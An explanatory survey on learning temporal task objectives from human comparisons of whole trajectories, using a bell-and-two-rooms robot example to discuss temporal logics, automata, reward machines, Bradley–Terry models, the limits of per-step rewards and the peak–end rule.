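# Learning Temporal Task Objectives from Human Comparisons of Whole Trajectories

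## What is being learned, and from what kind of feedback?

A temporal task objective is a goal that depends on the order or timing of events over a whole run of a task, such as bringing coffee only after somebody has asked for it, or keeping out of a restricted area until permission arrives. An engineer can write such a goal by hand, as a formula in temporal logic or as a reward function (the numerical score that a learning system tries to maximise). Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, note that writing the formula can be complex and error-prone, particularly for non-experts. Alternatively, a person can watch two complete runs and judge which is better, and a program can infer the objective from many such judgments. The person doesn't need training in logic or the ability to perform the task.

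A small example has most of the important features of the problem. A robot waits in a building with two rooms, A and B, and a corridor between them. A bell rings in one of the rooms. The robot then crosses the corridor, where nothing shows which room the bell rang in. It may enter either room any number of times, but it must end in the one where the bell rang.

### Environments, trajectories and traces

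The usual model of a robot acting step by step under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state, a reward function, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

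Six states are enough for the bell task: waiting, bell from A, bell from B, corridor, room A and room B. Chance determines which bell rings. There is only one corridor state, so a robot in the corridor that knows only its current state cannot tell which bell rang.

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. Most of it is irrelevant to the task, so a labelling function picks out the relevant events. Here it assigns a to "bell from A" and "room A", b to "bell from B" and "room B", and nothing to waiting or the corridor. The resulting sequence of letters is called the trace, or word. A run that goes through waiting, bell from A, corridor, room B, corridor and room A has the trace "a, b, a". The first letter is the call and the later letters are the rooms visited. The run succeeds if it includes at least one visit and the last letter is the same as the first.

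The choice of labels limits what can be learned. Two runs that differ only in how long the robot stood in the corridor have the same trace, so an objective defined on traces cannot distinguish them, even if the person watching preferred one.

### Rewards, with and without history

A per-step reward (or Markov reward) is a number r(s, a) that depends only on the current state and action. The return of a trajectory adds these numbers up, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

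return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only reward is a 1 in the final state. The direct run (waiting, bell from A, corridor, room A) then has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, and the run with the detour through room B has a return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. Discounting therefore favors faster runs, which the person may or may not prefer. In reinforcement learning, a program searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes expected return.

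A per-step reward for being in room A is the same number whichever bell rang, so no per-step reward on these six states can express the bell task. A history-dependent (non-Markovian) reward can depend on which bell rang because it takes the whole sequence so far as its input.

The idea of stating such rewards in a temporal logic goes back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*. Their motivating case is similar to the bell example: an agent earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone requested it earlier, perhaps within some number of steps. They attached numbers to formulas in a logic that looks backwards in time, reasoning that an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened. They also gave an algorithm that adds just enough history to the state for the reward to depend only on the current enlarged state, so that standard planning methods apply.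 A designer supplies both the formulas and the numbers.

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, extended this line of work to newer logics for finite traces. They specify a reward function as a list of formula-number pairs, and the agent collects the number whenever its trace so far satisfies the formula. The bell task needs a reward on complete traces only, because under their rule a robot with the trace "a, a, b" earns the bell reward at the second letter, when it is briefly in the right room, even though the run as a whole fails.

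### The bell task as a formula and as an automaton

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, is the logic in which the bell task is easiest to write. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give it the following operators, each of which is true or false at a given position in a trace:

- next φ holds if there is a following position and φ holds there;
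- φ until ψ holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one;
- eventually φ holds if φ holds now or at some later position;
- always φ holds if φ holds from now to the end of the trace;
- last holds only at the final position, and is shorthand for "there is no next step".

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first position. The bell task is then

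(a and next eventually (a and last)) or (b and next eventually (b and last)).

The trace "a, b, a" passes. Its first letter is a, so the left half is the one to check. A next position exists, and from there the trace reaches a position that is both the last one and an a. The trace "a, b" fails because its last letter is b. The one-letter trace "a" also fails, because next requires a following position and there is none. This is intended, since the robot heard the bell and never went anywhere. LTLf also has a weak next, which Patrizi's lecture slides describe as "if next step exists then at next step φ holds". If weak next replaced next, the formula would accept the robot that stays put.

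Some formulas have surprising meanings on finite traces. The logic was originally used on infinite traces, where "always eventually a" means that a keeps recurring forever. On a finite trace, De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it is true exactly when the last letter is a, so it could replace "eventually (a and last)" in the bell formula without changing the meaning.

A finite automaton expresses the same task as a machine. It reads the trace one letter at a time, and its current state is its only memory. Five states suffice for the bell:

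| Current state | Next state on a | Next state on b | Success if the trace ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Called from A, not there | Called from B, not there | No |
| Called from A, not there | Called from A, there | Called from A, not there | No |
| Called from A, there | Called from A, there | Called from A, not there | Yes |
| Called from B, not there | Called from B, not there | Called from B, there | No |
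| Called from B, there | Called from B, not there | Called from B, there | Yes |

On the sequence "a, b, a", the first a moves the automaton from idle to "called from A, not there", b leaves it in that state, and the second a moves it to "called from A, there". The automaton needs to track only which room called and whether the robot is in it now, not how many rooms the robot has visited or in what order.

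Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Brafman and colleagues say it is manageable in most cases. Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula, such as the two-state automaton that accepts only traces with an even number of letters. A learner that searches over automata can therefore choose from a larger set of possible tasks than one that searches over LTLf formulas.

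A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a number at each letter instead of accepting or rejecting at the end. Rens and colleagues illustrate this with a treasure hunt. An agent that obtains a map, hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller receives rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180 in turn. An agent that goes from the map straight to the jeweller and then to the treasure receives 10, 0 and 0.

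Pairing the environment's state with the automaton's state gives a product state, on which a history-dependent reward becomes a per-step reward. In the bell task, the corridor becomes two product states, "corridor, called from A" and "corridor, called from B". Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, state that a policy has the same expected value in the original problem with its reward machine as in the product.

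### Timed requirements on signals

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express requirements for which letters are too coarse, such as staying half a metre from a wall or arriving within thirty seconds. Its basic statements are inequalities on real-valued signals, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. An STL formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive when a signal satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and whose size measures the margin. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness so that "and" and "always" take the minimum of the values they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum.

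Let x be the robot's distance in metres past the doorway of room A, negative while the robot is outside. The readings at seconds 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −4, −2, 1 and −1. The robustness of "eventually, within seconds 0 to 3, x ≥ 0" is the maximum, 1, so the robot entered the room by a margin of one metre. The robustness of "always, within seconds 0 to 3, x ≥ 0" is the minimum, −4. Weighted STL multiplies the per-second values by positive weights before taking the minimum or maximum, which can change the number but never its sign.

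### What a comparison records

A program can learn a temporal task from several kinds of feedback, including comparisons. In Rens and colleagues' work, the environment gives rewards and the agent reconstructs the machine that generates them. Roy and Huang use accept-or-reject labels. In one of their examples, every pickup must be followed by a delivery before any other pickup. A simulated user accepts "pickup, deliver" and later rejects "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the learner finds the formula after 16 labels and one hint in plain language. Such labels show whether a trace is acceptable, but unlike comparisons, they cannot show that one acceptable trace is better than another.

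*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) defines a comparison data set as a finite set of triples (w, w′, v), where w and w′ are traces and v is the verdict. The verdict is that w is strictly better than w′, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. For someone who cares only about the bell, "a, b, a" is strictly better than "a, b". It is just as good as "b, b", because both traces end with the robot in the room the call came from.

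Rahmani and Fu illustrate incomparability with a bee robot that pollinates a garden of tulips, daisies and orchids on a limited battery. Its supervisor most prefers a run that pollinates tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower, and least prefers a run that pollinates nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. The supervisor places two outcomes between these but does not rank them against each other: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids.

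Incomparable traces differ from tied ones. If two traces are tied, they are equally good, so any trace that beats one must also beat the other. If two traces are incomparable, a third may beat one of them and be incomparable with the other. Mathematically, the person's preference is a preorder. Every trace is at least as good as itself, and if trace A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Some pairs of traces may have no relation at all.

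### From judgments to scores

People also make mistakes, and two people may disagree. The common way to allow for this is to give each trajectory τ a score R(τ) and to treat the judgment as a matter of chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))).

If a run with trace "a, b, a" has a score of 2 and one with trace "a, b" has a score of 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer "a, b, a" with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the scores differ by 3, the probability rises to about 0.95. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

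A program learns the scores by adjusting them to make the observed judgments as probable as possible. The penalty for each judgment is the negative logarithm of the probability the program assigned to the person's answer. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose "a, b, a" and 1.31 if they chose "a, b".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to large neural networks, and much later work on learning from human feedback follows the same pattern. Akrour and colleagues had already used human comparisons of whole trajectories in 2012. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people segments, clips of one to two seconds that contractors judged in three to five seconds each. This let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues for less than ten times the human time.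 With 30 minutes to five hours of human judgments per task, they trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Short clips suited those tasks, but a two-second clip of a robot entering room A may contain no bell, and then nobody can judge whether the robot did the right thing.

Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each segment, which pulls the two scores together. The penalty is 0.81 for scores of 2 and 1, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal. Incomparable pairs are left out of the data. This is hard to avoid with a single score, because any two numbers can be compared. Rahmani and Fu likewise object that methods built on Bradley–Terry assume a total order. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap in scores.

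The logistic curve is a conventional choice, and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) instead uses the cumulative normal distribution, with a parameter for the noise in people's judgments. It also gets its comparisons differently, by building preference pairs from corrections. To make a correction, a person watching the robot pauses it and supplies a corrective trajectory from that point.

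Either curve can be used with any score R(τ), including a sum of per-step rewards, the robustness of a formula, or the output of a network that takes the whole run as input. Methods that are restricted to per-step rewards are restricted by how they compute R, not by the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Three versions of the learning problem

How much the program knows at the start makes a large difference to what it has to find.

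In the most limited version of the problem, the formula is known and only the priorities must be learned. A hospital might specify that the robot must end in the room that called, arrive within thirty seconds and keep half a metre from the walls. Many runs satisfy all of these requirements, and staff may still prefer a slower run with more clearance to a faster one with less. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, learn the weights in a weighted STL formula from pairwise comparisons, rankings or demonstrations, and test the method on robot navigation and real Formula 1 data. The method is safe because positive weights cannot change the sign of the robustness, so no set of judgments can rank a run that violates the formula above one that satisfies it. However, somebody must first write the right formula.

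When the whole task is unknown, the program has the alphabet of events and the recorded comparisons, and must find both the temporal goals and the order among them. Rahmani and Fu represent the answer as a preference automaton, a deterministic finite automaton in which each state has a rank and the ranks are partially ordered. The five-state machine for the bell becomes a preference automaton with two ranks. The two states in which the robot is in the calling room are ranked "served", and the other three are ranked "not served", which is the lower rank.

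The size of the automaton depends on how finely the person distinguishes between traces. The automaton in the table above must rank the traces "a" (the robot never moved) and "a, b" (the robot went to the wrong room) equally, because they lead to the same state. If the person considers going to the wrong room worse than not moving, "not there" has to split into "has not moved" and "in the wrong room" for each call, and the smallest automaton has seven states.

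The remaining version learns only a scoring function, which assigns a number to behaviour, without a formula or automaton. Christiano and colleagues work in this setting. Their neural network gives a reward to each observation and action, and they add up the rewards over a segment. This version requires the least from the designer, who need not even choose an alphabet of events, but it produces no rule that a person could read and check. The reward can still depend on history if the designer builds that in. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues let it depend on the preceding four observations. For environments in which the current observation omits relevant information, they suggest a reward on the whole sequence, computed by a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary forward from step to step. In the bell task, a window of four observations would be enough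 for a direct run through a short corridor, but in a long corridor the call would fall outside the window.

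## Why can a per-step reward fail to express a preference about a temporal task?

A per-step reward gives the same amount for being in room A whichever bell rang. A short proof shows that such a reward cannot express the bell task, even with a different discount, rewards for actions, or rewards that change as the run goes on. An ordinary per-step reward also cannot express a second task, visiting A and then B, but some of the changes that fail on the bell task work there.

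### The bell task

There are four direct runs, in which the robot enters one room and stops: AA, AB, BA and BB. The first letter is the room the call came from, and the second is the room the robot entered. A person who wants the robot to go where the call came from prefers AA to AB and BB to BA.

If room x calls and the robot enters room y, the return is

r(waiting) + γ r(bell from x) + γ² r(corridor, enter y) + γ³ r(room y).

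The call x affects only the first two terms of the return, and the choice of room y affects only the last two. If f(x) is the sum of the first two and g(y) is the sum of the last two, the return is f(x) + g(y). Preferring AA to AB then requires f(A) + g(A) > f(A) + g(B), which means g(A) > g(B). Preferring BB to BA requires g(B) > g(A), so no choice of rewards can satisfy both preferences.

Changing the discount factor changes the sizes of f and g but leaves the split as it was. A time-dependent reward, which can pay different amounts for the same state at different steps, doesn't help either, because the robot reaches the corridor at the same step after either call. (If the bell in A always rang a second earlier than the bell in B, the clock would reveal the call and a time-dependent reward could exploit that.)

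Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability of preferring AA to AB is a logistic function of g(A) − g(B), and that of preferring BB to BA is the same function of g(B) − g(A). These probabilities always add up to 1, so the model cannot fit a person who answers correctly 95% of the time after each call. If the person is always right, the best fit depends only on the proportion of comparisons that follow each call, so collecting more in the same proportions does not help. When half follow each call, the best fit is g(A) = g(B), which gives every answer a probability of 50%. When 80% follow a call from A, the best fit is g(A) − g(B) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The model then gives an 80% chance that the person prefers BA to BB, and a robot maximizing this reward always goes to room A, even when the call comes from B.

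### Visiting A and then B

The second task has no bell. The robot starts in the corridor and makes two visits, and the person wants it to visit A first and B second. Each visit takes k steps, starts and ends in the corridor, and follows the same path every time. The discounted reward from a visit to A, counted from the start of the visit, is therefore a fixed amount u(A), and a visit to B likewise gives u(B). The second visit starts k steps after the first, so the return of visiting x and then y is u(x) + γᵏ u(y).

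The person prefers ab to aa, which requires u(B) > u(A). The person also prefers ab to ba, which requires

u(A) + γᵏ u(B) > u(B) + γᵏ u(A), or (1 − γᵏ)(u(A) − u(B)) > 0.

If γ is below 1, this means u(A) > u(B), which contradicts the first requirement. If γ is 1, the two returns are equal, so the reward can't express a strict preference. For example, let k be 3 and γ be 0.9. If only visits to A give a reward, of 1 each, ab has a lower return than aa (1 versus 1.729). If only visits to B give that reward, ab has a lower return than ba (0.729 versus 1).

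A time-dependent reward does help here. Suppose it gives 1 for a visit to A in the first k steps and 1 for a visit to B in the next k. Ignoring discounting, ab has a return of 2, aa and bb have a return of 1, and ba has a return of 0. This works because the task has a separate requirement for each visit, and the time step distinguishes the first visit from the second. The bell task requires only that the room match the call, and the time step is the same after either call, so it can't indicate which room is correct.

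Making the reward depend on time doesn't fully solve the problem, even in this example. With a time-dependent reward, the returns of ab and ba add up to the same total as those of aa and bb, so if ab beats both aa and bb, ba must be worse than both. No time-dependent reward can therefore express the preference of someone who favors ab and considers aa, bb and ba equally bad. The approach also requires every visit to take k steps, since otherwise the time step doesn't determine which visit is under way.

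### Which tasks have a reward at all?

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, usually credited to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal the agent receives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests a precise version of this claim, in which a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, using only a per-step reward.

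Whether she can depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a single desired policy, the answer is yes, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out, Alice can pay +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. This doesn't help with the bell, because a policy that sees only "corridor" cannot succeed after both calls. It also says nothing about how to rank imperfect policies. Abel and colleagues therefore studied three richer kinds of task:

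- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. (In a looser version, the acceptable policies need only be near-optimal and better than all the others.)
- A partial order on policies. The expected returns from the start state must agree with it.
- A partial order on trajectories of a fixed length. The discounted returns must agree with it.

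The bell preference is a task of the third kind. Their main theorem is that each kind includes at least one task that no per-step reward can express in some environment. They assume a finite environment with a given discount factor and deterministic policies and rewards, and they ignore whether a reward makes learning easier. Some tasks still can't be expressed even if Alice can choose the discount factor, or the transition probabilities, together with the reward.

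The theorem does not imply that every environment has such a task. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) overstates it as a claim about acceptable policies in any finite process. A process with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because a reward can favor either action or treat them alike, which covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

One of their counterexamples has the same structure as the bell task. It has two states with two actions each, and the only two acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. If a per-step reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the policies that repeat the same action are optimal too. In another counterexample, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable.

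Abel and colleagues also gave algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. The algorithms use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints. For the bell task, the unknowns are the per-step rewards and a margin ε, and the constraints are

return(AA) ≥ return(AB) + ε and return(BB) ≥ return(BA) + ε.

The program maximizes the margin ε. Because return(AA) + return(BB) equals return(AB) + return(BA), adding the two constraints gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the margin cannot be positive and the algorithm returns the result that no reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the constraints compare each acceptable policy with those that differ from it in exactly one action.

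The algorithms run in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If Alice can only use reward values from a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method is known for such problems. The test also treats the stated order as exact, so if a person contradicts themselves on a single pair of trajectories, the constraints conflict and the algorithm reports failure, even if a reward could express the underlying task.

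Abel and colleagues tested how often rewards fall short by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that could express them. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Failures are therefore not confined to contrived examples, although a random set of policies may not be a task anyone would want done.

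They also proved that even when some reward expresses a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them, so a reward that works in one hospital may need to be replaced in another.

### Which preferences reduce to a sum of rewards?

Another approach is to start from the person's preferences and ask what conditions they must satisfy. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classical conditions for preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known odds. Here the prizes in these lotteries are trajectories.

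- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: the rankings chain together, as in any preorder.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

A preference satisfies all four conditions exactly when each trajectory can be assigned a utility, a number whose expected value ranks the lotteries. The preference in the bell task satisfies them because we can assign AA and BB a utility of 1 and the other two runs a utility of 0.

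Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh asked what else is needed to break this single number into steps. Their first additional axiom is memorylessness. If two trajectories end in the same state, the person must rank the possible continuations in the same way after both. They proved that the five axioms hold exactly when utility has the form

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ),

where t is one transition, τ is the rest of the trajectory, r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. The multiplier works like a discount factor that can differ from one transition to another.

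The bell task violates memorylessness because the best continuation from the corridor depends on the call. Multipliers can make the choice of room matter more after one call than after the other, but they cannot solve this problem because they are positive and so cannot reverse the ranking of the rooms.

Multipliers can, however, express the preference for visiting A and then B. Suppose a visit to A gives a reward of 1 and multiplies later rewards by 0.9, while a visit to B gives 1.5 and multiplies later rewards by 0.1. The utilities are 2.35 for ab, 1.9 for aa, 1.65 for bb and 1.6 for ba, so the preferred run ranks highest. A robot that visits B first loses 90% of its later reward. The earlier proof for this task assumed the single fixed discount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't hold when discounts can vary.

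An undiscounted sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Under this axiom, a person can optimize each part of a run separately, ignoring the parts that are already fixed.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved a similar result for preferences over histories of observations and actions, without assuming that the environment is Markov. Their additional axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says that putting one more step t in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them:

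u(t, h₁) − u(t, h₂) = γ(t) (u(h₁) − u(h₂)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Let h₁ be "corridor, room A" and h₂ be "corridor, room B". The left side is positive if t is the bell from A and negative if t is the bell from B, but the right side cannot be positive for one t and negative for another. Bowling and colleagues show that the reward hypothesis, under their reading of its terms, holds for per-step rewards exactly when preferences satisfy the four classical axioms and this one.

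They also show what is available without the fifth axiom. The four classical axioms alone guarantee a history-dependent reward, which pays the change in utility at each step:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

In the bell task, let u be 1 while the robot is in the room that called and 0 otherwise. On the trace "a, a, b", the robot receives +1 at the second letter and −1 at the third, for a total of 0. It therefore doesn't keep the reward it collected before failing, as it would under Brafman and colleagues' rule. However, Bowling and colleagues note that computing such a reward may require remembering the whole run.

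Not everyone would accept the axioms as conditions on sensible goals. The supervisor of Rahmani and Fu's bee robot violates completeness by declining to rank two of the outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals whose outcomes are all comparable. Abel and colleagues allow partial orders, but their test checks only the pairs that the designer has ranked. A reward that passes the test still assigns a number to every trajectory, so it also ranks the pairs that the designer left unranked.

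Independence can fail when a task constrains averages. Bowling and colleagues give an example with four histories, and the same reversal of preference can occur with a hospital robot. Suppose the hospital wants the highest expected speed that keeps the expected safety score at or above 0. A fast run has a speed of 10 and a safety score of −1, and a slow run has a speed of 4 and a safety score of 0, so only the slow run is allowed. Now mix each run half and half with a very cautious run that has a speed of 0 and a safety score of 1. The mixture with the fast run has an expected speed of 5 and an expected safety score of 0, while the mixture with the slow run has 2 and 0.5. Both mixtures are allowed, so the hospital now prefers the one with the fast run.

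### Several objectives, risk and missed possibilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three families of tasks that a single per-step reward cannot always express. They required the reward to reproduce the person's whole ranking of policies, because a learning program in a complicated environment may never find the optimal policy and must then choose sensibly among imperfect ones.

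The first family combines several rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that if any single per-step reward reproduces the combined ranking in the same environment, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Many natural rules for combining rewards are not weighted sums. For example, a hospital might compare policies on collisions first and use delivery times only to break ties, or it might judge each policy by its worst score on any objective. Except in degenerate cases, no single per-step reward reproduces either ranking.

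*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) considers rewards with several components as an alternative for specifying sets of acceptable policies. According to Bowling and colleagues, Miura showed that these rewards can express strictly more than a single-number reward but violate at least one of the axioms.

A non-linear rule can even rank the four bell runs correctly using a per-step signal. Let the signal be +1 for a call from A, −1 for a call from B, −1 for entering room A and +1 for entering room B. Without discounting, AA and BB each total 0, AB totals 2 and BA totals −2, so the person can prefer totals closer to zero. But to choose a room, the robot has to know its running total in the corridor. That total is +1 after a call from A and −1 after a call from B, so it shows where the call came from, which the robot can't tell just from being in the corridor.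 Skalse and Abate describe a similar effect. When a policy is judged by its worst objective, the best next action can depend on how much of each reward the robot has already collected.

The second family involves risk. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution by applying a curved utility function to the total. Skalse and Abate show that, in general, no new per-step reward has a return equal to a curved increasing function of the original return.

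Modal tasks, the third family, depend on what the robot could have done. An example is the instruction that the robot should always be able to return to where it started. Two robots could follow identical trajectories in different buildings, but if a door locks behind one of them, only the other has obeyed the instruction. Comparisons of trajectories cannot teach this requirement unless the states or labels show whether a way back exists, so the per-step form of the reward is not the only problem here.

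In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found none that was the best practical choice. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every policy ranking that the other can, in every finite environment. Reward machines, linear temporal logic and limit-average rewards (which score the long-run average reward per step) are among five formalisms that can each express some task the other four cannot. The most general formalisms can express everything that those below them can, but the researchers suspect that none of these general formalisms is tractable to optimize in general. They also note that many methods for learning rewards from people implicitly assume a per-step reward, since the learned model outputs a number for each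 transition.

Their results cover only policies that depend on the current state, and this restriction can hide the failure on the bell task. Suppose room A calls 70% of the time, and a robot without memory enters room A with probability q. On direct runs it succeeds with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). A per-step reward of 0.7 for room A and 0.3 for room B has the same expected value (discounting aside), so it ranks all such policies correctly. But it still ranks BA above BB. So for a temporal task, a reward that ranks memoryless policies correctly may be wrong for a robot with memory.

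### Adding memory to the state

The main reply to these results is that they depend on how the designer defines the state. If the designer uses product states that include one bit recording which bell rang, a reward can assign 1 to the room whose bell rang and 0 to the other, which puts the four returns in the right order. The proof no longer applies, because runs after A's bell and runs after B's bell never pass through a common corridor state.

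Nobody in this debate disputes the repair, which is to put more information from the past into the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest it when preferences are not memoryless. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, resolve the two-state counterexample this way.

Adding this memory has since become routine. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses reward machines for it and extends them to noisy rewards, which a standard machine cannot represent because it outputs fixed numbers. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) pairs the environment with several reward machines at once.

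The state is not always a deliberate choice, though. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a model that predicts rewards from camera images, and acknowledges that it can give identical images the same reward even when they hide a difference that matters to the task. For example, a photograph of the robot in room A looks the same whichever bell rang. The paper suggests adding a memory unit or giving the model access to the whole trajectory. The problem seldom arises in the paper's simulated tasks because two cameras usually show the entire scene.

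The reply also confuses the memory needed to give the reward with the memory needed to earn it. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does. A designer who heard the bell can reward the robot correctly every time. But if the robot's state is still only "corridor", going to room A sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, and the robot can do no better than go to the room that is correct more often.

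A harder problem with the reply is that the designer has to know which bit to remember. If the designer adds the last room visited to the state, its value in the corridor on a direct run is "none" after either call, so the proof still holds. Memorylessness requires that two histories share a state only if the person would rank every continuation the same way after both. A designer who can check this already knows which past events matter to the task and how, which is much of what the comparisons were supposed to reveal.

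Remembering everything avoids having to choose what to remember, but it makes learning much harder. After the call and ten visits there are 2,048 possible traces, and if each is a separate state, a learner can't use a judgment about one to learn about the others. The number of states grows with the length of the history, which Abel and colleagues give as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. The five-state automaton for the bell handles all 2,048 traces, but a learner has to find one that works among nearly ten million ways to fill in the transitions of a five-state automaton with two input letters.

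The person's judgments can guide that search. If the person prefers AA to AB and BB to BA, the two calls need different states. Comparisons made only after calls from A could not show this. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, build the automaton from answers of this kind, so the designer supplies the alphabet of events and the possible outputs but need not specify what the automaton should store.

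## Do people's comparisons depend on history, and can a neural reward model capture it?

A sum of per-step rewards cannot rank the four direct bell runs correctly, but this matters in practice only if people's judgments also depend on history. They might because the task requires it, as when the right room depends on the call. People may also give some moments of a run, such as one bad moment or a good ending, more weight than others. Psychologists have studied this unequal weighting since the early 1990s, mostly with pain and film clips. Most of the work on tasks that depend on history comes from machine learning.

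### Judging an experience after it ends

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) found that people's judgments of experiences conflict with a rule they call temporal monotonicity, which says that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse and adding moments of pleasure makes it better. Judgments would follow this rule if people simply added up how an experience felt from moment to moment, which is the simplest account of how they judge it.

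In an experiment described in *From Experience to Memory*, participants watched short, plotless film clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and moved a slider to show how they felt at each moment. Afterwards they rated each clip as a whole. A weighted average of their feelings at the most extreme moment and the final moments best predicted these overall ratings. Psychologists call this the peak–end rule. According to *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, overall ratings were similar when participants didn't use the slider, and a longer delay before rating made no difference.

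In the best-known demonstration, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), participants held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. Most found the warmer water less painful, but still painful. When asked which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

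Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 throughout the first minute and then 7, 6 and 5 in the long trial's three extra ten-second periods. The total over all ten-second periods is 48 for the short trial and 66 for the long one, so a sum favors the short trial. The average of peak and end is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, so it favors the long trial, as people did.

A per-step reward could still fit this one choice, but it would then wrongly predict that people choose mildly painful water over no water at all. If we extend the short trial with 30 seconds out of the water, both trials last equally long, and the first minute cancels out because it is the same in both. The long trial can then have the higher total reward only if the reward is higher for a hand in mildly painful water than for a hand out of it, so a robot maximizing that reward would keep people's hands in the water.

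*Mental effort and discomfort* summarizes similar findings from colonoscopy patients. When patients recall their total pain, its peak, final level and average each help to predict what they remember; they do not add up the pain they felt. The paper found the same pattern for effort and discomfort during a demanding mental task, where the actual total did not predict people's ratings. Per-step rewards can capture part of this pattern, because an average ranks runs of equal length exactly as a sum does.

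The rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the influence of peaks and ends weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, when people rely more on general knowledge of such events. It also cites a study of three national samples in which people judged whole days. The duration-weighted average of their momentary feelings predicted those judgments best, and people largely ignored how the day ended. People usually compare two robot videos minutes after watching them, when peaks and ends should matter, but an uneventful run may be closer to an ordinary day than to a medical procedure.

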